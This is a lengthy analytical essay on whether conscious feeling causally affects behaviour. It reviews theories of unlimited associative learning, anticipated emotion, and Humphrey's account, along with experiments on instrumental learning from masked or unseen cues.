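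If the conjecture is correct, the ability probably evolved two or three times. Fossils of early vertebrates and arthropods suggest that brains capable of it first appeared in the Cambrian period, and Veit dates the first feelings to the same period. Octopuses and their relatives came some 250 million years later, under pressure from fish that hunted them. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that learning helped cause the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian, because animals that could learn found new foods and places to live and forced their prey and rivals to adapt. Birch and colleagues concede that no experiment could test this. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that telling one's own movements from outside events, moment by moment, may have mattered more than learning.

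Powerful learning would also have had a drawback. An animal that reacts to part of a pattern will often be wrong, as when it flees from a harmless vibration. Since an injury usually does more harm than an unnecessary escape, selection should favour many false alarms. Jablonka and Ginsburg infer that the first conscious animals suffered more than was useful to them, and that active forgetting evolved partly to reduce that suffering.

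### Camouflage and courtship

A predator eats the insects it notices, and those it overlooks survive to breed. If conscious perception determines which ones it notices, its experience affects what later generations of insects look like. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this mental selection and regard it as a new category, between natural selection that involves no minds and the artificial selection people use to breed plants and animals. It adds a form of feedback from one animal's experience to the evolution of another species.

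The young of the giant prickly stick insect hatch in ants' nests and look like ants. The adults look like the crumpled leaves they sit on, and stick insects rock gently when a breeze moves the leaves around them. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that such detailed disguises could evolve only because predators perceived colour, shape and movement together and ate the less convincing insects. The mimic octopus of Indonesia can imitate at least thirteen other animals, including flounders, jellyfish and sea snakes, in seconds. It does this mostly to avoid predators, but it also imitates crabs to get close enough to attack them.

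In courtship, the mate selects. A male Australian peacock spider raises brightly patterned flaps on his abdomen and vibrates them while he sways and waves his third pair of legs. If the display does not excite the female, she may eat him. Mental selection requires only the animal that chooses to be conscious. Bee orchids presumably feel nothing, but they have come to resemble female bees because male bees preferred the better imitations. Flowers pollinated only by wind, with no animal choosing among them, have neither colour nor scent.

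These examples show how one animal's perception can shape another species, but they are much weaker evidence that feeling is involved. For camouflage to improve, predators only need to catch poorly disguised insects more often than the others, and predators that told insects from leaves without any conscious experience would have the same effect. Most of the examples also concern the perception of compound patterns, which is only one of the five abilities. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge that the effects we attribute to consciousness depend on our theory of it, so mental selection is a consequence of their theory and not separate evidence for it.

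It also would not explain why feeling evolved, because the insect's better disguise does not benefit the predator. When choosers do benefit, as when a female's preference leads her to healthier mates, selection could refine the preference, but we would still need a reason to think that the preference works by being felt.

### Learning about a picture that nobody sees

The theory makes its clearest predictions about people, because they can say what they have experienced. Experimenters can flash a picture and follow it immediately with another that prevents people from seeing the first. They can also show pictures in the blind part of a blindsight patient's visual field. Birch and colleagues predict that simple learning may still occur in these conditions, but that unlimited associative learning will not.

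| People may still learn about an unseen picture when... | They should fail when... |
|---|---|
| the picture lasts until the outcome arrives | there is a gap between the two |
| it comes directly before the outcome | it is linked to the outcome only through another compound picture |
| they have to tell simple pictures apart | they have to tell new, compound pictures apart |
| its link with a reward stays the same | the link changes and they must adjust quickly |

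The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who later wrote the two joint papers, reviewed the existing experiments in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019). He reports that people had apparently learned to fear pictures they did not consciously see, including new and fairly complicated ones such as a photograph of a wallaby. So the first two abilities may not require awareness. But no experiment had convincingly shown second-order conditioning with new, compound pictures that people could not see. This gives the theory only limited support, because Birch knew of no experiment that had directly tested whether all the abilities together were possible without awareness.

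He considered two possible outcomes of the research. Psychologists might find the whole set without awareness as soon as they looked for it. Consciousness could still make such learning faster or more reliable, and Birch develops a claim of this weaker kind in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. Alternatively, second-order conditioning might require awareness even with simple cues. It would then be a sign of consciousness by itself, and both honeybees and snails would show it.

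Later evidence is mixed. Birch and colleagues (2021) cite experiments in which people seemed to need awareness of the cues even for single abilities: learning across a gap, learning which action is rewarded, and learning quickly that a cue's meaning has reversed. They call the evidence inconclusive but mostly supportive. The more recent *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* found no sign, in behaviour or electrical brain recordings, that people had learned to fear a cue unless they knew it predicted something unpleasant. However, this result is about awareness of the connection, while the theory's predictions are about awareness of the cue. The team also did not measure sweating, which had revealed learning in the wallaby experiment.

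Some evidence counts against this view. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the reversal too. Ginsburg and Jablonka could reply that flexible revaluation has to be quick. That seems fair, but they would need to say how quick. Otherwise, they could dismiss any animal that learned a reversal without awareness as too slow.

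The whole set is hard to test properly, partly because second-order conditioning is hard to produce in people at all. Lee (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans*, concludes that it is real but elusive. If people failed to learn a chain of associations from unseen pictures, we could conclude little unless they could learn the same chain from pictures they saw. *Early Auditory Event Related Potentials Distinguish Higher-Order From First-Order Aversive Conditioning* found early brain responses that separated the two kinds of learning, but no change in how pleasant people rated the tones. However, few people took part, and some may have worked out the connections. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg still listed the tests with masked pictures and blindsight patients as predictions.

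These experiments also do not directly test the feedback account, because they remove awareness of the cue while the person still feels the shock. If nobody could learn a chain of associations from unseen pictures, we would have reason to think that consciously seeing a cue helps people learn about it, but we would not know whether the painfulness of the shock had taught them anything.

### A marker or a function?

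Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that if unlimited associative learning marks consciousness, then the advantages of this learning are among the functions of consciousness. This follows only if being conscious helps an animal to learn. Such learning could be a good sign of consciousness without being something that consciousness does, if the two simply occur together, like haemoglobin and the redness of blood.

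One of their examples is thirst. Drinking relieves thirst many minutes before it restores the body's salt balance, so an antelope can leave a water hole before nearby predators attack. An unfelt signal that stopped the antelope drinking at the right moment would be as useful. Lacalli agrees with Ginsburg and Jablonka that an animal needs memory to take control of its own behaviour, but concedes that unconscious mechanisms could in principle produce equally good results.

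Mikhalevich thinks that unlimited associative learning faces the same problem as broadcasting, since a workspace could explain the learning even if feeling were a by-product. Mikhalevich also doubts that the learning can be a reliable marker of consciousness without a theory of why the two should go together.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka had already answered a related criticism from the philosophers Masciari and Carruthers, who argued that Birch and colleagues' list might be enough only for a limited kind of perceptual awareness and not for feeling. Birch and colleagues reply by starting from human consciousness and taking away whatever it can do without. People who have lost and recovered language report having been conscious in between, and some people are conscious without mental images. If we also remove inner speech, planning and the understanding of other minds, they say, we are left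 with something like the minimal workspace, which should still be enough.

The problem with this argument is that each case removes one ability from a brain that keeps nearly all the others. Someone without language still has a human cortex, a lifetime of memories and usually mental images. Consciousness may not require any single one of these, but a creature lacking all of them might feel nothing.

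Jablonka and Ginsburg also respond to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who thinks that a workspace can support intelligent behaviour without feeling and that only some birds and mammals feel. They reply that unlimited associative learning already involves the sense of self that Humphrey considers essential. They also hold that the processes behind this learning constitute minimal experience, much as coupled chemical reactions constitute life. If so, feeling is not a by-product of the learning machinery, because the machinery does not produce it as a separate thing. The position is coherent, but no experiment on learning could establish it alone, and Jablonka and Ginsburg admit that some gap remains between their description of the brain and experience itself.

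Birch and colleagues allow that people may be able to build machines that learn in this open-ended way with few or none of the eight features. They reply that such machines would owe their abilities to conscious designers, just as viruses depend on living cells, so the learning could still mark the point by which consciousness had evolved. This is a good defence of the marker, but they also accept that open-ended learning may be possible without feeling, so we would still need some other reason to think that feeling makes it work in animals.

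## Feelings as goals: anticipated emotion and valued experience

Feelings may also affect behaviour because people and animals want to have some of them and avoid others. Someone may keep a promise because they expect to feel guilty if they break it, or swim just because they enjoy it. In both cases, having or avoiding the feeling is part of the action's purpose, as well as a sign of how the action turned out.

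### Guilt after the party

In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue that conscious emotion usually follows an act and affects behaviour by making people review what they did. They think emotions seldom cause actions directly, in the way that most people would say fear makes us run and anger makes us fight.

One of their reasons is that conscious emotion arises too slowly to save someone who meets a tiger. They estimate that the person would need several seconds, and more likely minutes, to become aroused, recognise the arousal as fear and decide to flee on that basis. They therefore distinguish conscious emotion from automatic affect, a twinge of liking or disliking that can arise in about a tenth of a second and may not be conscious. The twinge starts the person running. Fear builds up during the escape or afterwards and leaves a bad association with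 the meadow where the tiger was, so that a twinge steers the person away from it next time.

Guilt is their main example. Suppose someone repeats a friend's secret at a party. The friend is upset, and the person feels guilty. The guilt makes them go over the evening, imagining how it would have gone if they had changed the subject. They form a rule, perhaps "if a friend tells me something in confidence, I keep it to myself". The memory also stays somewhat unpleasant. When a similar conversation starts months later, a twinge makes them anticipate feeling guilty again, so they say nothing.

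The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people often act on if-then rules they formed earlier. Baumeister and colleagues, who write that "the purpose of emotions is to control you", add that good feelings confirm the rule someone has just followed, while bad ones prompt them to revise it. This would explain why we can't simply decide to stop feeling guilty. If we could, we would have less need to behave better.

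This theory develops the feedback account for humans, but only some of its steps seem to need feeling. According to the theory, the later twinge may be unconscious. Expecting guilt doesn't require feeling it either, since a person can calmly know that they would regret something. Dickinson and Balleine said much the same about rats, whose plans could draw on stored values without any feeling at the time. Conscious feeling matters mainly between the act and the new rule, when it makes the person think.

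There is some evidence that emotion helps people learn. *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, a later chapter by Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues, describes a comparison of people's accounts of wrongs they had felt guilty about with accounts of wrongs they had not. The wrongs were similar in type and apparent severity, but the accounts with guilt more often mentioned learning a lesson and behaving differently afterwards. The chapter also cites evidence that people feel little emotion while doing habitual things, which fits this idea. James had noticed something similar about consciousness and habit.

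Another experiment in the same chapter is a reason to be cautious about the guilt study. People read a short biography of George Bernard Shaw and then vividly imagined an unrelated emotional episode. Those who became highly aroused reported learning more from the biography than the others did. The emotion came after the reading, so it can't have helped them take in the text. If strong emotion makes people believe they have learned something, people who felt guilty might report lessons whether or not they had learned any.

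### Freezing a mood

Some emotions seem to cause immediate action. Sad people may become more helpful, angry people lash out, and upset people eat sweets. Baumeister and colleagues reply that people in these states often act in order to feel better.

Their best evidence is a 1984 experiment in which Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini made some people sad and gave half of them a placebo, telling them it would keep their mood the same for an hour or two. Sadness led to more helping, but only among people who thought their mood could change. In later experiments, the same trick removed the effects of anger on aggression and of distress on eating junk food. If people help only when they expect helping to cheer them up, then an expected feeling is guiding what they do.

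The results depend on the story about the pill having no other effect on people's state of mind, which is hard to check. The basic effect may also be less reliable than the experiment suggests. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis, starts from the inconsistent results of studies on how unrelated emotions affect helping.

### What a count of significant results can show

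Nathan DeWall led an attempt to settle the matter by counting published tests of whether emotion is the link between a cause and its effect on behaviour or judgement. If rejection makes people more aggressive, for example, researchers can measure distress and see whether it accounts for the increase. For an early version of the count, DeWall, Baumeister and Brad Bushman went through more than four thousand articles in a leading journal and found nearly four hundred such tests. Current emotion was a statistically significant link in 17 per cent of the tests on behaviour and 18 per cent of those on judgement. Anticipated emotion was significant in 90 per cent of a much smaller number of tests.

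The later meta-analysis led by DeWall had similar results. Current emotion was significant in 22 per cent of tests, and anticipated emotion was significant in 87 per cent of a far smaller set of tests.

The 22 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing the power of the tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of tests come out significant when there is no effect at all. So

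share significant = share of real effects × power + share without an effect × 0.05.

If the tests had a power of 80 per cent, a 22 per cent rate of significant results would mean that emotion was a real link in about 23 per cent of cases. With a power of 50 per cent, the figure would be about 38 per cent, and with a power of only 22 per cent, emotion could have been a real link every time. Low power is quite possible, because tests of this kind need large samples and a mood questionnaire may miss a brief emotion or measure it at the wrong moment. The 22 per cent rate is also well above the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the count does not show that current emotion has no effect.

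The 87 per cent success rate for anticipated emotion may be inflated. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that researchers test current emotion almost routinely because they or their reviewers want to rule it out, and such researchers would be happy to publish a failure. Fewer people test anticipated emotion, and those who do probably expect it to matter, so their failures may stay unpublished. If half of all tests of anticipated emotion succeeded, and journals printed every success but only 15 per cent of the failures, a hundred tests would produce 50 published successes and about 8 published failures, a success rate of 87 per cent.

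The two kinds of test also differ in what they measure. Someone who says they would regret not buying a house has nearly said that they want to buy it, so it is no surprise that the answer predicts what they do. Counting significant results also doesn't measure how large the effects are. The figures are a good reason to study anticipated emotion more, but they don't show that it matters four times as much as current emotion.

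Baumeister and colleagues also rely on research in which people overestimated how long their emotions would last. They think this error is useful because expecting a strong feeling guides a choice, and the actual feeling fades before it can cloud the next one. Later experiments suggest that people were less mistaken than they seemed. Participants accurately predicted how intensely they would feel about an event, and overestimated only when asked how they would feel in general, a question most of them misunderstood.

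In four experiments, Heffner and colleagues offered people money, for instance in games where one player proposes how to split a sum. Participants reported how they expected to feel about the offer and how they felt once they saw it. The difference between the two predicted their choices, even after the researchers controlled for the difference between the expected and actual money. This difference in feeling resembles the prediction error in the learning rule, with feelings in place of rewards. The result is some of the better evidence that the feelings people report are relevant to what they then choose. As with Cabanac's ratings, though, unfelt brain activity could have produced both the reports and the choices.

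### Can anger make someone throw a punch?

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino defends the ordinary view that emotions cause actions. He thinks the argument from speed succeeds only because Baumeister and colleagues define an emotion as a slow conscious feeling. On that definition, fear comes only after we have recognised our own arousal, which is too late to start us running. A twinge of dislike then has to explain the running, and Scarantino argues that it can't explain emotional actions in general. Dislike leads to avoidance, but an insulted person tends to attack. An official caught taking a bribe wants to hide, which is a different kind of avoidance from fleeing a tiger. Emotional impulses also override other plans, which a dislike of meat on a menu doesn't do.

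He also answers the objection that fear can't cause running because frightened people often don't run. A cause need only make its effect more likely. Smoking causes cancer, although many smokers never get it, and a struck match starts a fire only if there is oxygen. Likewise, an emotion's effect on behaviour depends on the person's self-control and circumstances.

Scarantino also objects to the conclusion drawn from the pill experiments. Even if sad people help only to feel better, relief is the result of helping. The sadness comes first and gives them a reason to help, just as hunger gives people a reason to eat and eating relieves it.

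These arguments give the feedback account only limited help. On the version Scarantino prefers, a basic emotion is a built-in programme that responds to a quick assessment of the situation and produces an impulse to act. It can come before the action, but the argument doesn't require anyone to feel it. His point about hunger is more useful, because if hunger or sadness is unpleasant and people act to end it, then a present feeling motivates what they do. The contrast between current and anticipated emotion is also less sharp than it looks from the count, since the sad person has to feel bad now and expect to feel better later.

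### A meal or a drip

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, try to explain why feelings can be goals by proposing that every experience has intrinsic value, positive or negative, for the creature that has it. The taste of ice cream, for example, is good in itself to someone who enjoys it, whereas money is good for what it buys. They think this value explains why conscious creatures do anything for reasons of their own.

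One of their examples is hospital food. A drip and a meal can both restore a patient's nutrients, but even a bad meal has a taste, a smell and the act of eating. A slug, which they presume feels nothing, could rank foods by their calories and nutrients. If it also had feelings, it could like one food and dislike another that was equally nourishing, so its preferences would no longer depend entirely on its needs. They explain BASE jumping, or parachuting from cliffs and buildings, in the same way. The jumper can value the thrill more than safety.

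Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry support the claim about value with a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which people are offered a large reward for becoming a zombie. They expect most people would refuse unless accepting would save a loved one's life or cure cancer. The philosopher Andrew Lee objects that a life of constant suffering would make consciousness a bad thing to have. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry accept that an experience can have negative value, but guess that most people would still choose a moderately unpleasant life over none.

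The guess seems right, but it is little evidence about whether feelings cause behaviour. If zombies behave exactly as we do, a zombie who received this offer would also refuse it and explain how much it valued its experiences, so the refusal alone can't be evidence that feeling produced it. An epiphenomenalist can also agree that pain is bad in itself for the person in pain, because something can matter to someone without having effects.

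Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry go further and say that zombies would have no motivation to do anything. This contradicts the definition they start from, on which a zombie functions just as we do. They may mean that a creature without feelings would not care about anything, but then they have to show that caring, in their sense, is necessary for acting.

They also cite brain imaging of people judging the age of faces, houses and paintings. Their brain activity varied with how much they liked each one, as measured in a separate session. This suggests that we automatically evaluate what we see, even when the task doesn't call for it. But it doesn't show that the evaluation depends on feeling, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry allow that valuation can be unconscious.

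### Sugar and Goodhart's law

*The value of consciousness*, which the same two researchers wrote with Léa Moncoucy and Krzysztof Dołęga, adds a history of how feelings could have acquired this value. It proposes that feelings began as rough signals of what was good for an animal, which cannot observe its own fitness.

Once feelings motivated animals, however, animals could pursue the feelings themselves. Sweetness is a good guide to energy where food is scarce, but where sweets are cheap and plentiful, people who follow it eat too much sugar and damage their health. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law in economics, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe consciousness as a runaway process that began as an adaptation and then led animals to behave in ways that selection had not favoured and that sometimes reduced their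 fitness.

This explains some of the exceptions that James had to make to the match between feelings and survival. If alcohol produces a pleasant feeling that selection originally tied to something else, people will drink for the feeling. Harmful pleasures are therefore plausibly compatible with the feedback account's claim that pleasure evolved for its benefits.

Moncoucy and colleagues recognise that some of the examples are uncertain, because activities that seem useless may have benefits. Music may strengthen social bonds, and taking risks may impress potential mates. The researchers suggest that such benefits could have come later, once people already did these things for pleasure.

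They also consider the objection that an unfelt signal could have served the same function. They accept that this is possible in principle, but reply that feelings are more than a by-product because we seek the feelings themselves. Someone who wants a pleasant experience is trying to recreate the sensation, not to stimulate the opioid receptors in their brain.

That is true of what people have in mind, but it doesn't show that feeling has an effect beyond that of its underlying process. A thirsty person may want water without ever having heard of hydrogen, yet water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. In the same way, what we call a pleasant sensation might be certain activity in the brain, even though we think of it as a pleasant sensation when we pursue it.

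Pursuing a misleading signal doesn't require feeling either, because anything that learns from a substitute for fitness can end up pursuing the substitute. In the learning rule, sugar had a value of 4 for a hungry rat. If selection fixed that value when sugar was scarce, a creature with no feelings that followed the rule would overeat in a sweet shop as we do.

### Humphrey's wriggling animal

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks feeling gave animals something other than a motive to eat or flee. His account in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) begins with a simple animal drifting in an ancient sea. Light, pressure and chemicals reach its surface, and it responds to each with a particular wriggle of acceptance or rejection.

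As its life becomes more complicated, the animal needs some record of what is happening to it. It can get one easily by keeping a copy of the commands it sends to its own muscles. If it is commanding the wriggle it makes in response to salt, salt must have arrived. Later, wriggling in response to everything becomes a disadvantage, but the animal still needs the record. The response therefore becomes private, as the commands stop producing movement and go instead to the part of the brain that maps the body and receives signals from the senses.

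This change creates a loop, because the commands now alter the activity that produces further commands. Humphrey suggests that activity in the loop could settle into a stable pattern that keeps recreating itself, which mathematicians call an attractor. Selection could then alter the pattern through small changes to the circuit. He thinks we experience such a pattern as a sensation that lasts for a moment and has its own quality, such as redness.

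To find out what sensations are for, he asks what we would lose without them. People with blindsight do not feel that their ability to see belongs to them, and he thinks that if we had no feelings in any of our senses, our sense of self would disappear. In his account, animals that gained feelings began to matter to themselves, and then to recognise that others had selves too. They could work out what another animal was feeling by imagining themselves in its place, which would help them in social life.

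Humphrey has two reasons for limiting feeling to mammals and birds. These animals are active in all weathers, so they have more use for a sense of themselves as independent individuals. They also have warm brains, and nerve signals speed up by about 5 per cent for each degree Celsius. Warming a brain from 15 to 37 degrees makes its signals nearly three times as fast, which shortens the delay in any loop. He finds signs of selfhood in the behaviour of dogs, parrots and chimpanzees, including seeking sensations for their own sake, but not in frogs, lobsters or octopuses. He suspects that if genetic engineers gave an octopus feelings, it would gain so little from them that the new genes would soon disappear.

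Humphrey calls the sequence "something of a try-on" and expects it to be at best partly right. The argument about temperature seems weak, because the delay in a loop depends on its length as well as the speed of the signals, and a bee's brain is so small that even slow signals could get round it quickly. It is also unclear why a self-sustaining pattern would feel like anything. Humphrey answers that the brain represents what is happening to us as having qualities such as redness without having them itself, just as the text of *Moby-Dick* is about a white whale without being white. This is a good reason not to look for red patches in the brain, but it doesn't explain why the brain's representations would be felt when those in a novel are not.

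### Does "it matters to me" explain motivation?

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think that experiences matter to us and so move us to act, and Humphrey thinks that feeling makes animals matter to themselves. In everyday life, "because it matters to her" can be a good explanation of what someone does. If a woman swims for enjoyment and not to train for a race, we can predict that she will get out when the water becomes too cold to enjoy.

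It is less clear that this explains why she has any motivation at all. If we ask why she seeks the enjoyment, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would say that enjoyment is good in itself. She then needs no further purpose to justify her swim, but this doesn't explain how the goodness of an experience causes her to swim. If "it matters to her" means only that she tends to pursue it, the phrase restates what we wanted to explain. If it means that she feels its goodness, we need evidence that the feeling, and not just the brain's evaluation of swimming, contributes to what she does.

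Mikhalevich makes the difficulty more precise with a distinction from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On one view, valence is a quality of experience, and pleasantness is good in itself. Valence is then always conscious, but we still have to explain how it affects choices. On the view Carruthers favours, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is. Such a representation could readily guide choices and learning, but it need not be conscious. Selection could then have favoured valence without consciousness, which was Mikhalevich's objection to accounts like Veit's.

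If Humphrey's theory is right, bees, frogs and octopuses find food, escape from predators and choose between options although nothing feels good or bad to them, so feeling can't be what makes animals act in the first place. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry could instead claim only that feeling explains actions that serve no bodily need, such as climbing a mountain for the view. This seems more defensible, but they mention that artificial agents can be designed to keep as many options open as possible. Such an agent would explore its surroundings without any bodily need, and presumably without enjoying it.

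Pain asymbolia lets us check whether pain matters to a person separately from what they do about it. Moncoucy and colleagues describe patients with this condition, usually caused by damage to connections deep in the brain, who can tell where an injury is but say that they no longer care about it. They show no distress, do not ask for the harmful stimulus to stop, and do little to protect themselves even when it could cause lasting damage. Their reports are evidence, independent of their behaviour, that the pain doesn't bother them. They stop caring about pain and also stop protecting themselves, as the feedback account predicts. But the damage may have destroyed the brain's evaluation of the injury along with its unpleasantness, and losing the evaluation would be enough to explain why the patients stop protecting themselves. To separate the effects of evaluation and feeling, we would need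 people whose brains still evaluated a harm or reward that they did not feel.

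## Experiments that remove awareness

It is hard to remove the feeling of a burn without changing the rest of the brain's response to it. Sight is easier to work with because experimenters can stop people from consciously seeing a picture that still reaches their eyes. If awareness of the picture contributes to behaviour, people should perform worse without it.

If people do a task just as well with a picture they can't consciously see, they didn't need to be aware of it for that task. If they do worse, awareness may have mattered, but the methods that prevent awareness usually also weaken the picture's effect on the brain, and that might explain the worse performance.

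In the experiments where people learned to fear unseen pictures, they only had to react. The feedback account is about actions and their consequences, so a better test has people choose what to do and learn from the result. Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental conditioning. Dickinson and Balleine's rats did it when they pressed levers for sugar water.

### Gambling on hidden symbols

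Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, had twenty people gamble on symbols they could not see. Each symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images, which masked it. On each trial, people could take a risk or play safe. The risky choice won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and made no difference after a third. The experimenters told people to follow their intuition.

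By the end, people were choosing correctly about 63 per cent of the time. They won £7.50 on average, when guessing would have won them nothing. When they later saw the symbols clearly for the first time, they recognised none of them but liked the winning ones better than the losing ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, rose and fell much as it would under a prediction-error rule like the one for the hungry rat.

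Even this result suggests that people played much worse because they could not see the symbols. Pessiglione and colleagues point out that with visible symbols they would have played almost perfectly after a trial or two. Nobody doubted that awareness helps, so the dispute that followed was about whether people can learn in this way without any awareness of the cue.

To check that the masks worked, the team flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked people whether they noticed any difference. People were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The team left out two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts.

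Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) found a similar result with arrows in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*. They showed students an arrow for 10 milliseconds and then masked it. The arrow's direction indicated whether a gamble would win or lose. Four of the 25 students could tell the arrows apart in a later test, so the researchers excluded them. By the end, the other 21 were accepting about 65 per cent of the winning gambles and 40 per cent of the losing ones. When analysed individually, 13 of the 21 had learned.

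In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow, to draw attention away from it. This time only 2 of 22 students learned. Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that this kind of learning requires attention but not awareness. They acknowledge that the oval may instead have made the mask more effective, letting less information about the arrow through. If their explanation is right, some of what awareness seems to contribute to learning may come from attention, since people usually attend to what they are aware of.

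### Seen cues that count as unseen

Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, found no learning once they had accounted for what people could see. They showed 29 people pictures of objects, such as a briefcase, for 67 milliseconds between masks. In each pair of pictures, gambling on one won money and gambling on the other lost it. They varied the pictures' visibility by adding random speckle, starting from the amount at which each person could identify a picture about half the time.

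| Amount of speckle | Gambled on the winning picture | Gambled on the losing picture |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 87% | 27% |
| One and a half times as much | 67% | 36% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 41% |

The difference in the last row was small enough to be chance. Reber and colleagues then tested how well each person could identify the pictures at every level, using as many trials as in the gambling task. Learning declined as the pictures became harder to see. From this trend, they predicted that someone who could not identify the pictures at all would not learn. They suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken faint seeing for not seeing, partly because their tests of awareness were too short.

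Suppose, for example, that one of two symbols flashes and someone correctly identifies it 63 per cent of the time, perhaps by catching a corner or a curve. Once they know which symbol wins, they will choose correctly 63 per cent of the time, like the people in Pessiglione and colleagues' study. If we flash two symbols in a row and ask whether they were the same, the person will be right when they identify both or mistake both, and the probability of that is 0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.53. So someone who sees enough to gamble well would do barely better than chance, which is 50 per cent, when comparing symbols.

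A short test makes this worse. In the 120 trials that Pessiglione and colleagues used, this person would get about 64 right, but the usual statistical threshold for doing better than guessing is 71. They would reach 71 about one time in eight, so the test would usually class them as unable to see the symbols. Over several hundred gambles, however, a success rate of 63 per cent would be clearly better than guessing.

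This may not be the whole explanation. The twenty people averaged 48 per cent correct when comparing symbols, with a margin of error that only just reaches 53. Those who compared symbols more accurately tended to win slightly more money, but with so few people the correlation could easily be due to chance.

Removing people who see the cues doesn't solve the problem either. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) warns against selecting unaware people or trials after the fact. If a hundred people can all tell two cues apart 60 per cent of the time and each takes a 20-trial test, about 24 of them will get 10 or fewer right by chance. An experimenter who keeps only those 24 will seem to have a group that can't tell the cues apart, although they see them as well as everyone else and will learn just as much. This is regression to the mean, because people chosen for a low score on an unreliable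 test will usually score closer to their true level next time. Mastropasqua and Turatto made a milder selection of this kind when they removed the students who did best.

### A check on every trial

The psychologist Lina Skora and her colleagues have run a series of experiments with stricter checks. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) first hid cues with masks and rewarded people with money, as Pessiglione and colleagues had. In a second experiment, they showed a cue to one eye and a flickering pattern to the other, which can keep the cue out of awareness for longer than a mask can. This let the cue, the action and the outcome overlap in time, which matters because learning across a gap may itself need awareness. They also replaced money with a primary reward, one that people enjoy without having to learn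 its value, such as food. People did not learn in either experiment.

The team later repeated the 2008 study, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, as a registered replication, in which reviewers approve the method before data collection. FORRT's database of replications lists this as the only attempt and records that it failed.

People did not learn in these experiments, but the results don't show which step failed. The unseen cue may never have acquired a value, or it may have acquired one that could not influence the choice. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tried to separate these possibilities by letting people learn with visible symbols and then masking the same symbols.

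The team recruited 38 people and analysed about 25 in most comparisons. For one symbol in each pair, people won a token if they pressed a key and lost one if they didn't. For the other symbol, the outcomes were reversed. People had 70 trials to learn and 70 more to use what they had learned. The symbols were pale, so the team could show them for about a quarter of a second on average and still keep most of them out of awareness. After each trial, people judged whether the symbol was symmetrical, the feature that distinguished the two symbols in each pair. They then said whether they had any confidence in this judgement, even a hunch. The team excluded every trial on which someone was both right and confident, and anyone for whom this happened too often.

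The team scored choices on a scale where 0 means that a person pressed equally often for both symbols. People who learned with visible symbols scored 2.90, roughly the score for pressing for 93 per cent of the winning symbols and 7 per cent of the losing ones. Those who learned with masked symbols scored 0.03. When the team masked symbols that people already knew, the score fell to −0.26, which was not reliably different from 0. So people could not act on what they had learned about a symbol without seeing it.

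The strict check may have lowered this last score a little. Suppose someone who has learned the symbols is somewhat confident on 30 out of 100 masked trials and identifies the symbol correctly on 17 of those. The team would drop the 17 and keep the 13 on which the person misperceived the symbol and so probably chose wrongly. Even if unseen symbols helped them to choose correctly on 55 per cent of the other 70 trials, they would be right on only about 46 per cent of the 83 that remained. The check could hide a small unconscious effect in this way, but it's much less likely to hide near-perfect performance like what people had shown when they could see the symbols.

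In the earlier experiments, in which people tried to learn from masked cues, the more likely error is in the opposite direction. If the awareness check misses a few trials in which people saw the cue, the results should show unconscious learning where there was none. The absence of learning is therefore more convincing than it would be if the check were simply unreliable.

### Habits that need a cue

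Habits should be the easiest behaviour to trigger without awareness, since people seem to respond to a familiar cue with little awareness and without considering how much they still value the result. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested whether a cue that people don't consciously see can set off a habit.

The experimenters gave people 400 training trials with four symbols, each standing for one of two ice creams. People learned to take the ice cream when it was worth a point and to decline it when it would lose them one. The experimenters then changed which ice cream was valuable, so the trained response was still correct for two symbols but wrong for the other two. Someone acting from habit should do well with the first two and badly with the others. The table gives the percentage of correct responses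 from the 75 of 100 recruits whose results were usable.

| Symbol | Correct response | Visible | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth taking before and after the change | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Worth taking only after the change | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Worth passing before and after the change | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Worth passing only after the change | Pass | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people did much better when the habit was still correct. With masked symbols, the habit made no difference, since the two "take" rows are nearly equal and so are the two "pass" rows. The "pass" rows are higher because people passed more often than they took, probably since passing meant doing nothing.

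A driver may have to see a red light to brake by habit, and still do it without deliberating or remembering the light afterwards. Höhmann and colleagues do not conclude that habits require thought. They also point out that people can learn to win rewards from patterns they see clearly but cannot describe, so being aware of a cue is different from being aware of what it predicts.

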